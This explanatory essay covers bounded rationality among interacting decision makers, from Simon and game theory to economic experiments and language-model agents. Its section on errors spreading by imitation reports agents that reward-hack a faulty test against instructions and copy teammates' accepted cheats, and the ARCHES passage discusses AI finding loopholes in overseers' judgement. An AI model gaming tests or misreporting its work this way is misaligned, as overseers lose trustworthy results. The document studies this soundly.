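# Multiple imperfect decision makers: why AI systems that interact with people and with each other need models of bounded rationality

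## What is an imperfect decision maker, and what changes when there are several?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among actions when their results are uncertain. Game theory extends it to situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, such as drivers at a junction or bidders at an auction. Both theories start from an ideal participant who knows the options, has consistent preferences, and calculates without error or effort. People do not fit that description, and neither do AI systems, which run on finite computers and often on poor information. Research on multiple imperfect decision makers concerns what happens when such participants affect one another, and how each should allow for the others' limits.

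A decision maker, or agent, is any person, organisation or machine that chooses among actions to reach a goal. An imperfect one departs from the ideal choice because it lacks information, time, attention or computing power. This matters to AI researchers in practice because a system that works among people or other AI systems acts on some expectation of what those others will do, and the most convenient expectation is that they will choose perfectly.

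### The ideal, in a small game

The American social scientist Herbert Simon did more than anyone to challenge this ideal, and also stated it clearly. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), gives the usual rule for choice under uncertainty. For each action *a*, take every outcome *s* that might follow, multiply its value *V(s)* by its probability *P<sub>a</sub>(s)*, and add up the results:

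$$V(a) = \sum_{s} V(s)\,P_a(s)$$

The sum is the expected utility of the action, and the ideal decision maker takes the action with the largest sum.

In a game, the uncertainty is about what the other players will do. In an invented example, a warehouse robot has to fetch a part while a worker walks through the same area. The robot can use a short aisle or a long one, and the worker can keep to the marked lane or cut across the short aisle. Each cell lists the robot's payoff (points its owner set for speed and safety), then the worker's.

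| | Worker keeps to the lane | Worker cuts across |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the short aisle | 10, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Robot takes the long aisle | 8, 5 | 8, 4 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected utility, given what a player believes the others will do. If the worker cuts across with probability *q*, the short aisle is worth 10(1 − *q*) to the robot and the long aisle is worth 8, so the short aisle is the best response as long as *q* is below 0.2.

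A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. In this game's only equilibrium, the robot takes the short aisle and the worker keeps to the lane. Neither gains by switching alone, since the robot's payoff would drop from 10 to 8 and the worker's from 5 to 4.

To reach that outcome, the worker only has to be rational, because keeping to the lane is better for the worker whatever the robot does. The robot must also assume that the worker is rational, which sets *q* to zero. If we change one number, so that cutting across gives the worker 6 when the robot takes the long aisle, each one's best choice depends on the other's, and each has to form an expectation about the other's expectation. Game theorists often deal with this regress by assuming common knowledge of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows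 that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Even this assumption does not determine the outcome of the altered game, because "long aisle, cut across" is also an equilibrium.

The rule of expected utility does not require *q* to be zero. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) recounts how Kadane and Larkey made this point in two controversial papers. They argued that a rational player maximises expected utility given some probabilities for the others' moves, and that no standard of rationality determines how to arrive at those probabilities. Whether the other players are rational is an empirical question.

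Suppose somebody watches the worker in the original game for a month and finds that he cuts across 30% of the time. The short aisle is now worth 7 and the long aisle 8. A robot programmed to play the equilibrium takes the worse route every time, and its only error is its assumption about the worker. The loss is small only because of the payoffs chosen here. If a blocked aisle means a collision worth −50 instead of 0, the short aisle is the right choice only while *q*, the probability that the worker cuts across, stays below one in thirty. The equilibrium stays the same because it is calculated as if the worker never makes mistakes, so the harm they would do is left out.

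### Simon's alternative

According to Simon's 1955 paper, an ideal decision maker must attach a definite payoff to every outcome, rank the outcomes consistently, and know the probability of each. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in situations of any complexity. He proposed treating the decision maker's limits as part of the problem, so that some of the "environment" of a choice lies inside the decision maker's body. An animal's computing capacity restricts what it can do, just as its top speed does.

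Choice under such limits is called bounded rationality. Its best-known mechanism is satisficing, which means searching only until an option is good enough. For example, a house seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller doesn't need a list of all possible buyers or any probabilities. Simon also tried a similar procedure on two chess positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, but examining fewer than 100 could be enough for a player who looks only for clearly won positions.

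A satisficer stops searching when it finds an option that meets its aspiration level, which rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) argues that this differs from optimising with search costs included, because the satisficer doesn't have to estimate the costs and returns of further search. An optimiser would need those estimates to stop at the optimal moment, in a situation that was already too complicated to optimise.

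The same lecture traces the idea back to a case with two decision makers. In 1934–5 Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. The two heads appeared to agree about the objectives and did not seem to be competing for power, yet they fought continually over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. They couldn't follow the textbook advice to balance the marginal return of one against the other, because nobody could measure those returns, and the rough notions they used instead were incompatible. One official saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the other saw it as a place for children to play under adult guidance. An observer who assumed both were perfectly rational would probably have concluded that they wanted different things.

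Simon conceded that economists might patch up the classical theory well enough for stable, competitive economies, where "outguessing" plays little part. He thought the case for replacing it became strong under uncertainty and imperfect competition. Game theory had clarified the concepts involved in those situations, but it had not produced satisfactory descriptions of behaviour or, in most cases, advice usable within "the limited computational powers of men and computers". Simon therefore recognised early on that having several decision makers creates difficulties for computers as well as people.

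### Kinds of limit, and how they differ from goals

"Imperfect" covers several different things, and the warehouse worker could be any of them:

- Noisy choice. He means to keep to the lane and usually does, but sometimes slips. Logit choice, a rule by which better options are chosen more often but not always, puts this into a formula.
- Few steps of reasoning. In the altered game, he thinks about his own route but not about what the robot will do, or he predicts the robot without considering that its program also predicts him. Level-k models count these steps.
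- Missing information or attention. He has never noticed the lane markings. Simon's model separates the options open to a decision maker from the smaller set that he or she actually considers.
- Systematic bias. His errors lean in one direction: he always underestimates the robot's speed, say. Simon's lecture has a real example, a study with Dearborn in which executives read the same business case. Sales executives found a sales problem in it and manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organisation.
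- False beliefs. He thinks that cutting across saves two minutes when it saves none. Given the belief, the choice is sensible.

Several of these can occur in one person, and a bias may well cause a false belief. Telling them apart still matters because they lead to different predictions. A 30% estimate of how often a worker cuts across is about right for one who slips at random, but badly wrong for one with a false belief, who cuts across every time until somebody corrects him and then stops. Fresh paint on the floor helps only the worker who never saw the lane.

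Having an unusual goal is not one of these imperfections. If the worker likes the short cut, so that it is worth 6 to him and the lane is worth 5, he will cut across every day without making a mistake. A robot that only has to keep out of his way can ignore the difference between a mistake and a preference, but a system that is supposed to help him has to distinguish them, because it should correct a mistake and respect a preference.

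Behaviour alone often does not show whether someone failed because they lacked the ability or because they did not want to succeed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) illustrates this with two law students who fail the same exam. One has a poor memory and reads slowly, so the natural conclusion is that this student tried but could not pass. The other has a prodigious memory and reads fast, so this student probably did not much care about passing. An observer reaches different conclusions about what the students wanted only because of what the observer already knew about their abilities.

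### Machines as imperfect decision makers

The machine in the warehouse could be a fairly simple program, but much of the current interest is in language-model agents, AI systems that use a large language model to take actions, often on someone's behalf. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, explains how a model becomes an agent. In its basic form, the model maps a prompt to a response and keeps nothing afterwards. An agent runs the model in a loop, in which it takes in observations, reasons about them, acts through software tools, and stores what happened for the next round. The agent composes its course of action from a goal, typically stated in ordinary language, instead of following steps someone wrote beforehand.

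Such an agent is bounded too. Foster lists its available actions, interfaces, permissions and computing power as limits, and includes runaway resource use and hijacking by hostile content among its recurring failures. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, point out that language models can look irrational because people judge them by standards other than the ones they were trained to meet. On that view, some of a machine's apparent errors are closer to unusual goals than to limits.

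### Describing and prescribing

A descriptive theory describes how decision makers choose, while a prescriptive (or normative) theory describes how they should choose. Expected utility is mainly prescriptive, though economists have also used it descriptively. Satisficing began as a description but can also serve as advice. Simon's lecture says that someone with limited means can look for the best solution to a simplified version of the problem or an acceptable solution to a more realistic one. Neither approach is better in general. AI researchers have another standard, bounded optimality, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi define as doing at least as well in expectation as any other agent with the same computing resources.

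For a single decision maker, the two kinds of theory can be kept separate. An adviser who knows the odds of rain can say whether to carry an umbrella without knowing how people actually make that choice. With several decision makers, the theories have to be combined, because what the robot should do depends on what the worker will actually do. Advice to one participant therefore has to describe how the others choose, including any limits on their ability to choose well.

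Two workshops at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, took up this problem in December 2010 and 2011. Tatiana Guy and Miroslav Kárný of the Czech Institute of Information Theory and Automation organised them with the physicist David Wolpert, then at NASA, and others. Kárný and Guy had already observed that dynamic decision making had an accepted normative theory for one participant but none for several. In the abstract for the first workshop, *Decision Making with Multiple Imperfect Decision Makers*, Kárný, Guy and Wolpert ask how to formalise rational choice for a participant with limited abilities to think, act and evaluate, and how to build a workable prescriptive theory that respects those limits. In the book that grew out of that workshop, *Decision Making with Imperfect Decision Makers*, Guy, Kárný and Wolpert (2011) write that real decision makers make the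 theoretically optimal choice "surprisingly infrequently", so imperfection should count as an inherent feature of them.

Both workshop texts also make the blunter claim that imperfect participants cannot apply the theory of Bayesian games. In these games, players are unsure about one another's payoffs or information, as they are in nearly all real games. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) laid out the basic model. In the modern form, which Manea teaches at MIT in *Bayesian Games*, each player has a "type" that represents their private information. Each type has a probability distribution over the unknown payoffs and the other players' types. In equilibrium, every type of every player makes a best response.

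The workshop texts state the claim without arguing for it, but there are two apparent reasons for it. Other players' types include their beliefs, so a belief about types is also a belief about beliefs about types, and so on. The economist Marco Serena calls this infinite chain of mutual expectations inherently difficult for a player to carry out mentally. Thinking also takes effort. The second workshop's proposal, by Guy, Kárný and colleagues (2011), lists the inclusion of "deliberation effort" in the design of strategies as unsolved. Simon's objection to optimal search suggests why, since deciding how much to think itself requires thought.

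Standard models usually assume a common prior, which means that all players start from the same beliefs and come to differ only because they learn different things. *Behavioral Players in a Game* (2019) argues that this assumption fails even when only some players are limited, or "behavioural", and the rest are fully rational. On this account, the players' starting beliefs must differ, private information cannot explain the difference, and the definitions of equilibrium have to change.

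Players might still reach an equilibrium without calculating it, through practice or imitation. Guy and colleagues grant something close to this when they note that real societies, organisms and engineered systems cope with imperfection, often efficiently. They wanted a theory that explains this success and can turn it into advice. So "cannot be applied" is best read as a claim that a limited participant cannot use Bayesian games as a procedure for making decisions. The theory may still predict well in some cases.

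### The problem in AI safety

Critch and Krueger brought the question into AI safety in 2020. ARCHES goes through 29 research directions for their bearing on human survival, and the fifth is "predictive models of bounded rationality". A good model of this kind would say which decisions are too hard for a given system, and which are easy enough, considering the computing power it has. The report distinguishes three cases:

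1. People account for the limits of AI systems. Critch and Krueger's everyday comparison is an attorney with the best of intentions who barely got through law school. A client with a serious lawsuit might look for someone more skilled, and good intentions in an AI system would not make up for weak abilities either.
2. AI systems account for the limits of people. A system that learns what someone wants has to put some of that person's failures down to memory or attention, or it will take mistakes for wishes.
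3. AI systems account for the limits of other AI systems.

Human oversight involves at least two imperfect decision makers, the overseer and the AI system. To decide how closely to supervise the system, Critch and Krueger would like a lower bound on the overseer's abilities and an upper bound on the system's, so that the system cannot find loopholes in the overseer's judgement.

They acknowledged that no satisfactory theory existed to supply such bounds. One obstacle is that obeying the laws of probability takes computation. Two logically equivalent statements must have the same probability, but discovering that they are equivalent may take a great deal of work, and a reasoner who has not yet done it will assign them different probabilities. This makes models of agents with perfectly consistent beliefs unrealistic. Garrabrant and colleagues had made some progress in 2016 with a model of a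 reasoner whose beliefs approach consistency over time, but it gives no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and no useful estimate of the computation a task requires. Competition adds another obstacle, because competitors have reason to deceive. If one agent fools another, it is unclear whether, under a theory of rational belief, the victim is at fault for being fooled or the deceiver for acting in bad faith.

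By 2026 the concern had moved to systems already in use. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* for the research community around AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Their running example is a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. It has to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints, and mistakes from deliberate departures, while negotiating with other people who may misstate their own constraints. They warn that a language model can give a plausible account of what a person intends without keeping that account consistent or revising it properly in light of new evidence.

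Mirsky and colleagues propose combining the language model with an explicit, revisable model of each partner. The language model suggests interpretations, and a separate structured record holds the partner's supposed beliefs and goals, the evidence for them and the remaining uncertainty. Engineers could then inspect the record and find contradictions. This is a research programme, and they report no experiment showing that it works. They also acknowledge that partner models have historically taken a lot of engineering to specify. They sensibly suggest testing whether such models help a system anticipate people, ask questions at the right moments and recover from misunderstandings, over time and with different partners.

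### The argument in premises

The case for modelling other participants' limits comes down to four premises:

1. What a decision maker's action achieves depends on what others do.
2. Those others, whether people or machines, depart from the ideal in systematic ways.
3. A best response to ideal players can be a poor response to real ones.
4. To assume that others are rational is already to use a model of them.

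A system that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes must therefore model the other decision makers, and it has reason to prefer a model that includes their limits.

The second premise, that errors have a pattern, most needs empirical support. If they had none, a model could do little more than allow for some randomness. The first premise is true of any game by definition, though how strongly participants affect one another varies and has to be measured in each case. The warehouse game shows that the third premise can hold, but only experiments can show how often it does and how large the resulting losses are.

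The fourth point is conceptual, and people tend to resist it because perfect rationality looks like the neutral starting place. Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions by arguing that a theory need only predict well enough for its purpose. That standard is fair, but the rational model has to meet it too. For a robot, that means predicting the worker in front of it, which is harder than predicting the average of a market.

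A reader could accept all four premises and still deny that designers should build models of bounded rationality. Training with sufficiently varied partners may teach a system to cope with their errors without an explicit model, and simpler rules of interaction may make those errors matter less.

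## Do individual errors cancel out when decision makers interact?

A more basic doubt about the need for such models is that individual errors may cancel out in a group. If one driver leaves too early and another too late, the traffic looks much as it would if both had left on time. Many economists have relied on this idea because it lets them keep models of rational people even though they know real people are different.

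Independent errors tend to cancel out when they are averaged. If 100 people each make such an error of about 10 units, their average typically misses the right answer by only about 1, because the average's error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. But if all 100 miss by 10 in the same direction, the average also misses by 10, and adding more people with the same bias doesn't help.

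Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, point out that many of the errors psychologists have documented tend to go in the same direction. They also doubt that experience or competition will remove them. Some errors of probability survive repeated trading in laboratory markets. Irrational traders who take bigger risks may earn higher returns and stay in business, and competition does not force consumers with inconsistent preferences out of the market. The best evidence that errors cancel comes from laboratory auctions in which Gode and Sunder replaced the traders with programs that bid at random, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. Prices still converged to the competitive equilibrium. Yet other similar auctions have produced persistent mispricing, so the useful question is when errors cancel.

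### Complements and substitutes

The answer depends largely on how one participant's action changes what the others want to do. Actions are strategic complements if each participant wants to do more of something when the others do more of it, and strategic substitutes if each then wants to do less. Price cuts are often complements, since a firm whose rivals cut their prices usually has reason to follow. Output is typically a substitute, because a firm that expects its rivals to produce more does better to produce less. Warehouse robots do better to match each other when choosing which side of an aisle to drive on, but to spread out when choosing between two narrow aisles.

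In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985) and *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), the economists Haltiwanger and Waldman studied groups that mix sophisticated agents, who forecast the others correctly, with naive ones, who do not. When the agents' actions are complements, the naive agents have disproportionate influence, because the sophisticated ones have a reason to go partly along with them. When the actions are substitutes, the sophisticated agents have disproportionate influence, because they have a reason to do the opposite, which offsets some of the error.

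A small linear model shows the size of the effect. Let *A* be the average choice in a large group. A sophisticated agent's best choice is *c* + *bA*, where *b* is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero if the others don't matter. If everyone were sophisticated, the average would settle at *A\**, the solution of *A\** = *c* + *bA\**. Now suppose that a share *q* of the group always chooses *A\** + *d*, an error of *d*. The average becomes

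$$A = (1-q)(c + bA) + q(A^* + d)$$

Without the error, the same equation holds with *A\** in place of *A* and *d* equal to zero. Subtracting one from the other leaves an equation for the miss, *m* = *A* − *A\**:

$$m = (1-q)\,b\,m + qd \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{qd}{1-(1-q)b}$$

With a fifth of the group erring by 10 (*q* = 0.2, *d* = 10), the results are:

| | Sophisticated agents move by | Average misses by |
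|---|---|---|
| Others don't matter (*b* = 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Complements (*b* = 0.9) | +6.4 | 7.1 |
| Substitutes (*b* = −0.9) | −1.0 | 1.2 |

As *b* approaches 1, the miss approaches *d*, so the whole group ends up nearly as far off as its limited minority. With substitutes, the miss is smaller but still not zero.

The formula assumes that the sophisticated agents know how many others err and by how much, and that the remaining agents know this too. If they wrongly took everyone to be rational, they would all choose *A\** and the average would miss the equilibrium by 2 in every row. Better models of people therefore do not automatically improve the result for the group. Under complements, a correct model of other people's limits increases the average's distance from the equilibrium from 2 to 7.1, although each agent who uses the model does better than it would by ignoring it.

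A wrong model of what others will do can cause errors even when no agent is limited. Suppose everyone can choose well but believes the average will be 10 too high. Each then chooses 10*b* away from equilibrium, which is 9 too high under complements and 9 too low under substitutes. Substitutes dampen errors only if some participants forecast the average correctly.

Individual errors can also affect the equilibrium when forecasts are right on average. In *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate* (1989), Haltiwanger and Waldman compare this case with the usual, stronger assumption that each person's forecast is right. The two assumptions typically lead to different equilibria, and the gap grows with the strength of complementarity. The linear model above can't produce this gap because its average choice depends only on the average forecast. The gap requires responses to forecasts that are nonlinear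 or differ from person to person.

How much this matters in a real economy is hard to estimate. *Heterogeneous Forecasts and Aggregate Dynamics* (Bomfim, 2000) models a business cycle in which some people forecast by a rule of thumb. When complementarity was strong enough, even a small minority of these forecasters made swings in output last longer than the shocks or the minority's size would suggest. But published estimates of the strength of complementarity ranged from 0.1 to 0.49 and higher, and Bomfim could find no good estimate of how many people use such rules, so the model had to cover a wide range of values.

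Decision makers can also miss the equilibrium without being worse off. Berman and Heller (2020), in *Naive Analytics Equilibrium*, model firms that misread their own sales data, underestimate how strongly customers react to prices, and so charge too much. When the firms' choices are strategic complements, all the firms earn at least as much as in the Nash equilibrium, because each firm's high price lets the others charge more. When they are strategic substitutes, profits are lower. The firms' gain presumably comes at their customers' expense, so whether an error hurts depends on whose payoff one counts.

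### Prices after a shock

In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Fehr and Tyran (2007) tested the theory with 76 students at the University of Zurich, who played in fixed groups of four for 30 periods. Each period, every player chose a price from 1 to 30 and wrote down the average price they expected from the other three. A player's payoff depended only on their own price and the others' actual average, and players could look it up in a table. In ten groups the best price rose with the others' average (complements), and in nine groups it fell just as steeply (substitutes). The two conditions were otherwise the same, including the equilibrium and the cost of a forecasting error of a given size.

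After period 15, the experimenters halved the amount of money in the game. This cut the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5 but left the players' purchasing power at equilibrium unchanged. Everyone knew about the change before choosing again, so rational players who expected each other to be rational would have moved to the new prices at once. Two common weaknesses made this harder. The tables showed payoffs in money terms, so a player could mistake large sums for large purchasing power, an error economists call money illusion. An unsure player could also start from the old price and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

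In the first period after the change, the average price was 1.2 below the new equilibrium in the substitutes groups and 6.6 above it in the complements groups. The average in the substitutes groups never differed significantly from equilibrium after that. In the complements groups, it stayed significantly too high for eight periods and only reached equilibrium in the twelfth. Over the first two periods, 67% of players with substitutes chose exactly the equilibrium price, compared with 23% of players with complements.

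In both conditions, the players chose close to the best price given the prices they expected from the others. But in the first period, players with complements expected the others' prices to be 8.0 above equilibrium, while players with substitutes expected them to be only 0.9 above.

Haltiwanger and Waldman's mechanism explains part of this. Fehr and Tyran simulated groups in which some players are backward-looking, meaning they expect last period's average to continue, and the others forecast correctly. With one correct forecaster in a group of four, prices settle in period 18 under substitutes and in period 26 under complements. With none, they settle in period 27 under both. But no single mix of players fits the data from both conditions. The substitutes data look as if one player in four was backward-looking, while the complements data, after the first period, look as if all four were.

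So the situation seems to have changed how well people reasoned, as well as how much their errors mattered. Fehr and Tyran think this is because sticking to old expectations is a more obvious and expensive mistake under substitutes. In a group with three backward-looking players, a backward-looking player's forecast misses by 2 under complements and by 17 under substitutes. The explanation is plausible, though they didn't separate the effect of noticing an error from the effect of losing money because of it. Either way, we can't safely assume that a measure of people's rationality in one game applies to another.

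Beliefs about other people's errors can also do more harm than the errors themselves. Fehr and Tyran (2005) describe an earlier game with complements in which some students played against three computers that they knew would respond optimally. These students adjusted their prices quickly after a monetary shock, even when the tables showed money amounts. When four people played together, prices adjusted slowly, and the players' income fell by roughly half during the adjustment. Most players apparently weren't very confused themselves but expected others to be, and with complements that expectation was enough to keep prices high.

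The players in that game eventually reached equilibrium. A variant of the game had two equilibria, a good one with low prices and a bad one with high prices and lower real payoffs. Groups that saw payoffs in money terms drifted to the bad one. Several players tried for a while to pull their group out by setting very low prices, but this was costly and they gave up. Almost everyone who played the same game against rational computers learned to reach the good equilibrium.

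Camerer and Fehr (2006) apply the same logic to motives as well as reasoning in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* A selfish minority can bring down cooperation if its behaviour gives everyone else a reason to copy it, while a cooperative minority can sustain cooperation if its behaviour gives selfish people a reason to cooperate. A group can also end up near Nash equilibrium if its careful thinkers offset the careless ones, or far from it if they imitate them. Camerer and Fehr judge that newer theories of bounded rationality and social preferences predict group outcomes better than the traditional theory does.

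### When everyone makes the same mistake

Traffic is a standard example of substitutes, since a driver who expects a crowd on one road prefers the other. The theory so far implies that individual errors in traffic should mostly cancel out. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a case where they did not.

In their game, a number of commuters choose between two identical roads every day. If *n* of the *N* commuters take a road, the trip on it lasts 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and nobody can then gain by switching alone. The commuters were 50 language-model agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode off. Each agent saw the rules, its own recent trips and a daily message that was the same for all. Ezaki and colleagues compared four messages, with ten runs of 60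 days each:

| Daily message | Mean travel time, minutes | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | Swung back and forth, less widely |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 | Stayed near an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 | About 96% stayed on one road |

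The one-sentence warning made the agents expect a rush to the emptier road, so they stayed where they were and the rush didn't happen. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and any one of the 47 could cut its trip to 26.4 minutes by switching. This split is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, yet the agents almost never switched, even when Ezaki and colleagues let the runs continue to day 100.

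The arithmetic of the game shows why the errors didn't cancel. If *p* is the share of commuters on one of the roads, the average trip takes

$$T = 60 + 160\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

If every commuter tossed a coin, *p* would differ from one half only by chance, and the expected loss would be 40/*N* minutes, which is 0.8 minutes for 50 commuters and less for a larger group. If every commuter leans the same way because they all reasoned to the same guess about each other, and 96% end up on one road, the loss is about 34 minutes whatever the size of the group.

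When actions are substitutes, only somebody with a better forecast can correct such an error. Here hardly anyone had one, because copies of the same model read the same sentence and usually drew the same conclusion. As in the earlier example of a wrong belief that everybody shares, adding more copies would add more of the same error.

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with 240 people, in twelve groups of 20. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and six saw the tip with the warning. Both sets stayed near an even split, and their trips averaged about 62 minutes. Groups of 20 agents took 73 minutes when shown the travel times and 96 minutes when shown the tip with the warning. Not all the people forecast well. Some regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, and on average they followed it about half the time. Among the agents who saw the warning, 98 out of 100 followed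 the tip on fewer than a tenth of days, compared with 11 out of 120 people. The variety in people's responses is a likely reason they stayed near an even split, although the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

Giving the agents different information helped them too. In groups of 20, the mean trip took 71 minutes when all the agents saw travel times, 95 minutes when all saw the warning, and 65 minutes when 15 saw travel times and 5 saw the warning.

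In another 24 groups, people and agents shared the roads, and everyone saw the tip with the warning.

| Agents among the 20 commuters | People's mean trip, minutes | Agents' mean trip, minutes | Whole group, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The people now did what Haltiwanger and Waldman's sophisticated agents do. They took the road that the AI agents avoided, on 65% of days with 5 AI agents in the group and on 91% with 15. They did this without knowing what share of their group was AI. When asked afterwards, they guessed 63% on average where it was 25%, and 69% where it was 75%. Trying the roads and keeping to the faster one seems to have been enough, so people don't always need the knowledge that the theory assumes, at least in a game with quick and clear feedback.

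With 15 agents, though, there were too few people to restore the balance. If all 15 agents take one road and all 5 people take the other, the trips last 80 and 40 minutes, which is close to what happened. The average of 71 minutes does not show this difference. If owners bear the consequences of their agents' choices, the people who delegated would have the longer trips.

The effect was much weaker in other model families. The warning also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash away from the tipped road, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their average trips, respectively, and neither model settled on a single road. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini cut the average trip with the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But reasoning does not always prevent crowding, since the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded one road even when it saw the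 tip without the warning. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other. Ezaki and colleagues did not test populations that mix several models, which would be the most direct way to check whether crowding occurs because the agents all run the same model.

### Errors that spread by imitation

The agents on the roads never saw each other's reasoning. When agents work in teams and read each other's output, an error can also pass from one to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to tailor their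 code to the tests and had to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could open a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted", 94% of those who saw it also cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

These are not strategic complements in the strict sense, because a teammate's cheating doesn't raise the score an agent gets for its own cheating. Instead, it changes what the agent treats as allowed or is able to do. The effect on the group is much the same as that of a large positive *b*, in that a few deviations lead most of the other agents to deviate too.

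Vaid's evidence supports both permission and know-how as causes. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label affects whether agents copy. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated, which suggests that a working example is tempting even when labelled "rejected". A shared sentence could also lead agents to cheat, just as one caused problems on the roads. Merely telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted led 30 out of 68 to cheat.

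Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from one agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. Timing made a large difference in smaller teams. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record already showed as accepted.

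Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used one kind of programming task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they give little evidence of how often such a chain starts by itself. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid recommends testing models with other agents' graded work in view, since testing GPT-5.6 Luna on its own would have found only the 7%.

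## How can noisy choice be written as a formula?

The harm that errors do in a group depends on how common they are and in which direction they go, so allowing for them requires predicting both. The simplest useful prediction is that people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace this idea to psychologists who asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People answered reliably when the difference was large and did little better than chance when it was small. Economists applied the same idea to differences in expected payoff.

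### The logit rule

The most common version gives each action *a* a weight that grows exponentially with its expected payoff *V(a)*, and divides by the sum of all the weights so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

This is logit choice, which AI researchers often call Boltzmann rationality. The rationality parameter β (many economists write λ) sets how strongly choices follow payoffs. With only two actions, the probability depends on nothing but β and the difference between their payoffs:

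$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V(a) - V(b))}}$$

The warehouse worker gets 5 for keeping to the lane and 4 for cutting across, a difference of 1. The rule then predicts:

| β | How often he cuts across |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.85 | 30% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| Infinity | Never |

A worker with a β of zero ignores the payoffs and chooses at random, while one with an infinite β always makes the better choice, however small the difference in payoff. A worker who cuts across on 30% of his trips has a β of about 0.85.

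The formula is more useful than the bare count because it also predicts behavior in situations nobody has observed. If the owner makes cutting across lose the worker two points instead of one, the same β predicts that he will do it about 16% of the time. The robot should take the short aisle whenever that figure is below 20%, so its best response changes. The prediction is reliable only if β stays the same.

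### Why this formula and not another?

One justification for the logit rule is that people misperceive payoffs. Suppose a person sees each payoff with a random error added and picks the action that looks best. If the errors are independent and all follow the same extreme value distribution, the person's choices follow the logit rule exactly. Normally distributed errors produce a very similar curve.

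The other justification treats errors as the result of saving effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with a decision maker who has some habitual probability *p<sub>0</sub>(a)* of taking each action and can move to new probabilities *p(a)* by thinking. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of the result, that less probable results cost more, and that two steps cost the same as one step to the same place. Only a logarithm meets these conditions. The decision maker therefore maximises

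$$\sum_a p(a)V(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected payoff. The second measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the habitual ones, and 1/β is the price of moving. At the best choice of *p*, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the following quantity has to be equal for all actions:

$$V(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} + 1\right)$$

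Solving for *p(a)* gives

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

This is the logit rule if all actions start out equally likely. Otherwise, a person with a β of zero acts from habit instead of at random.

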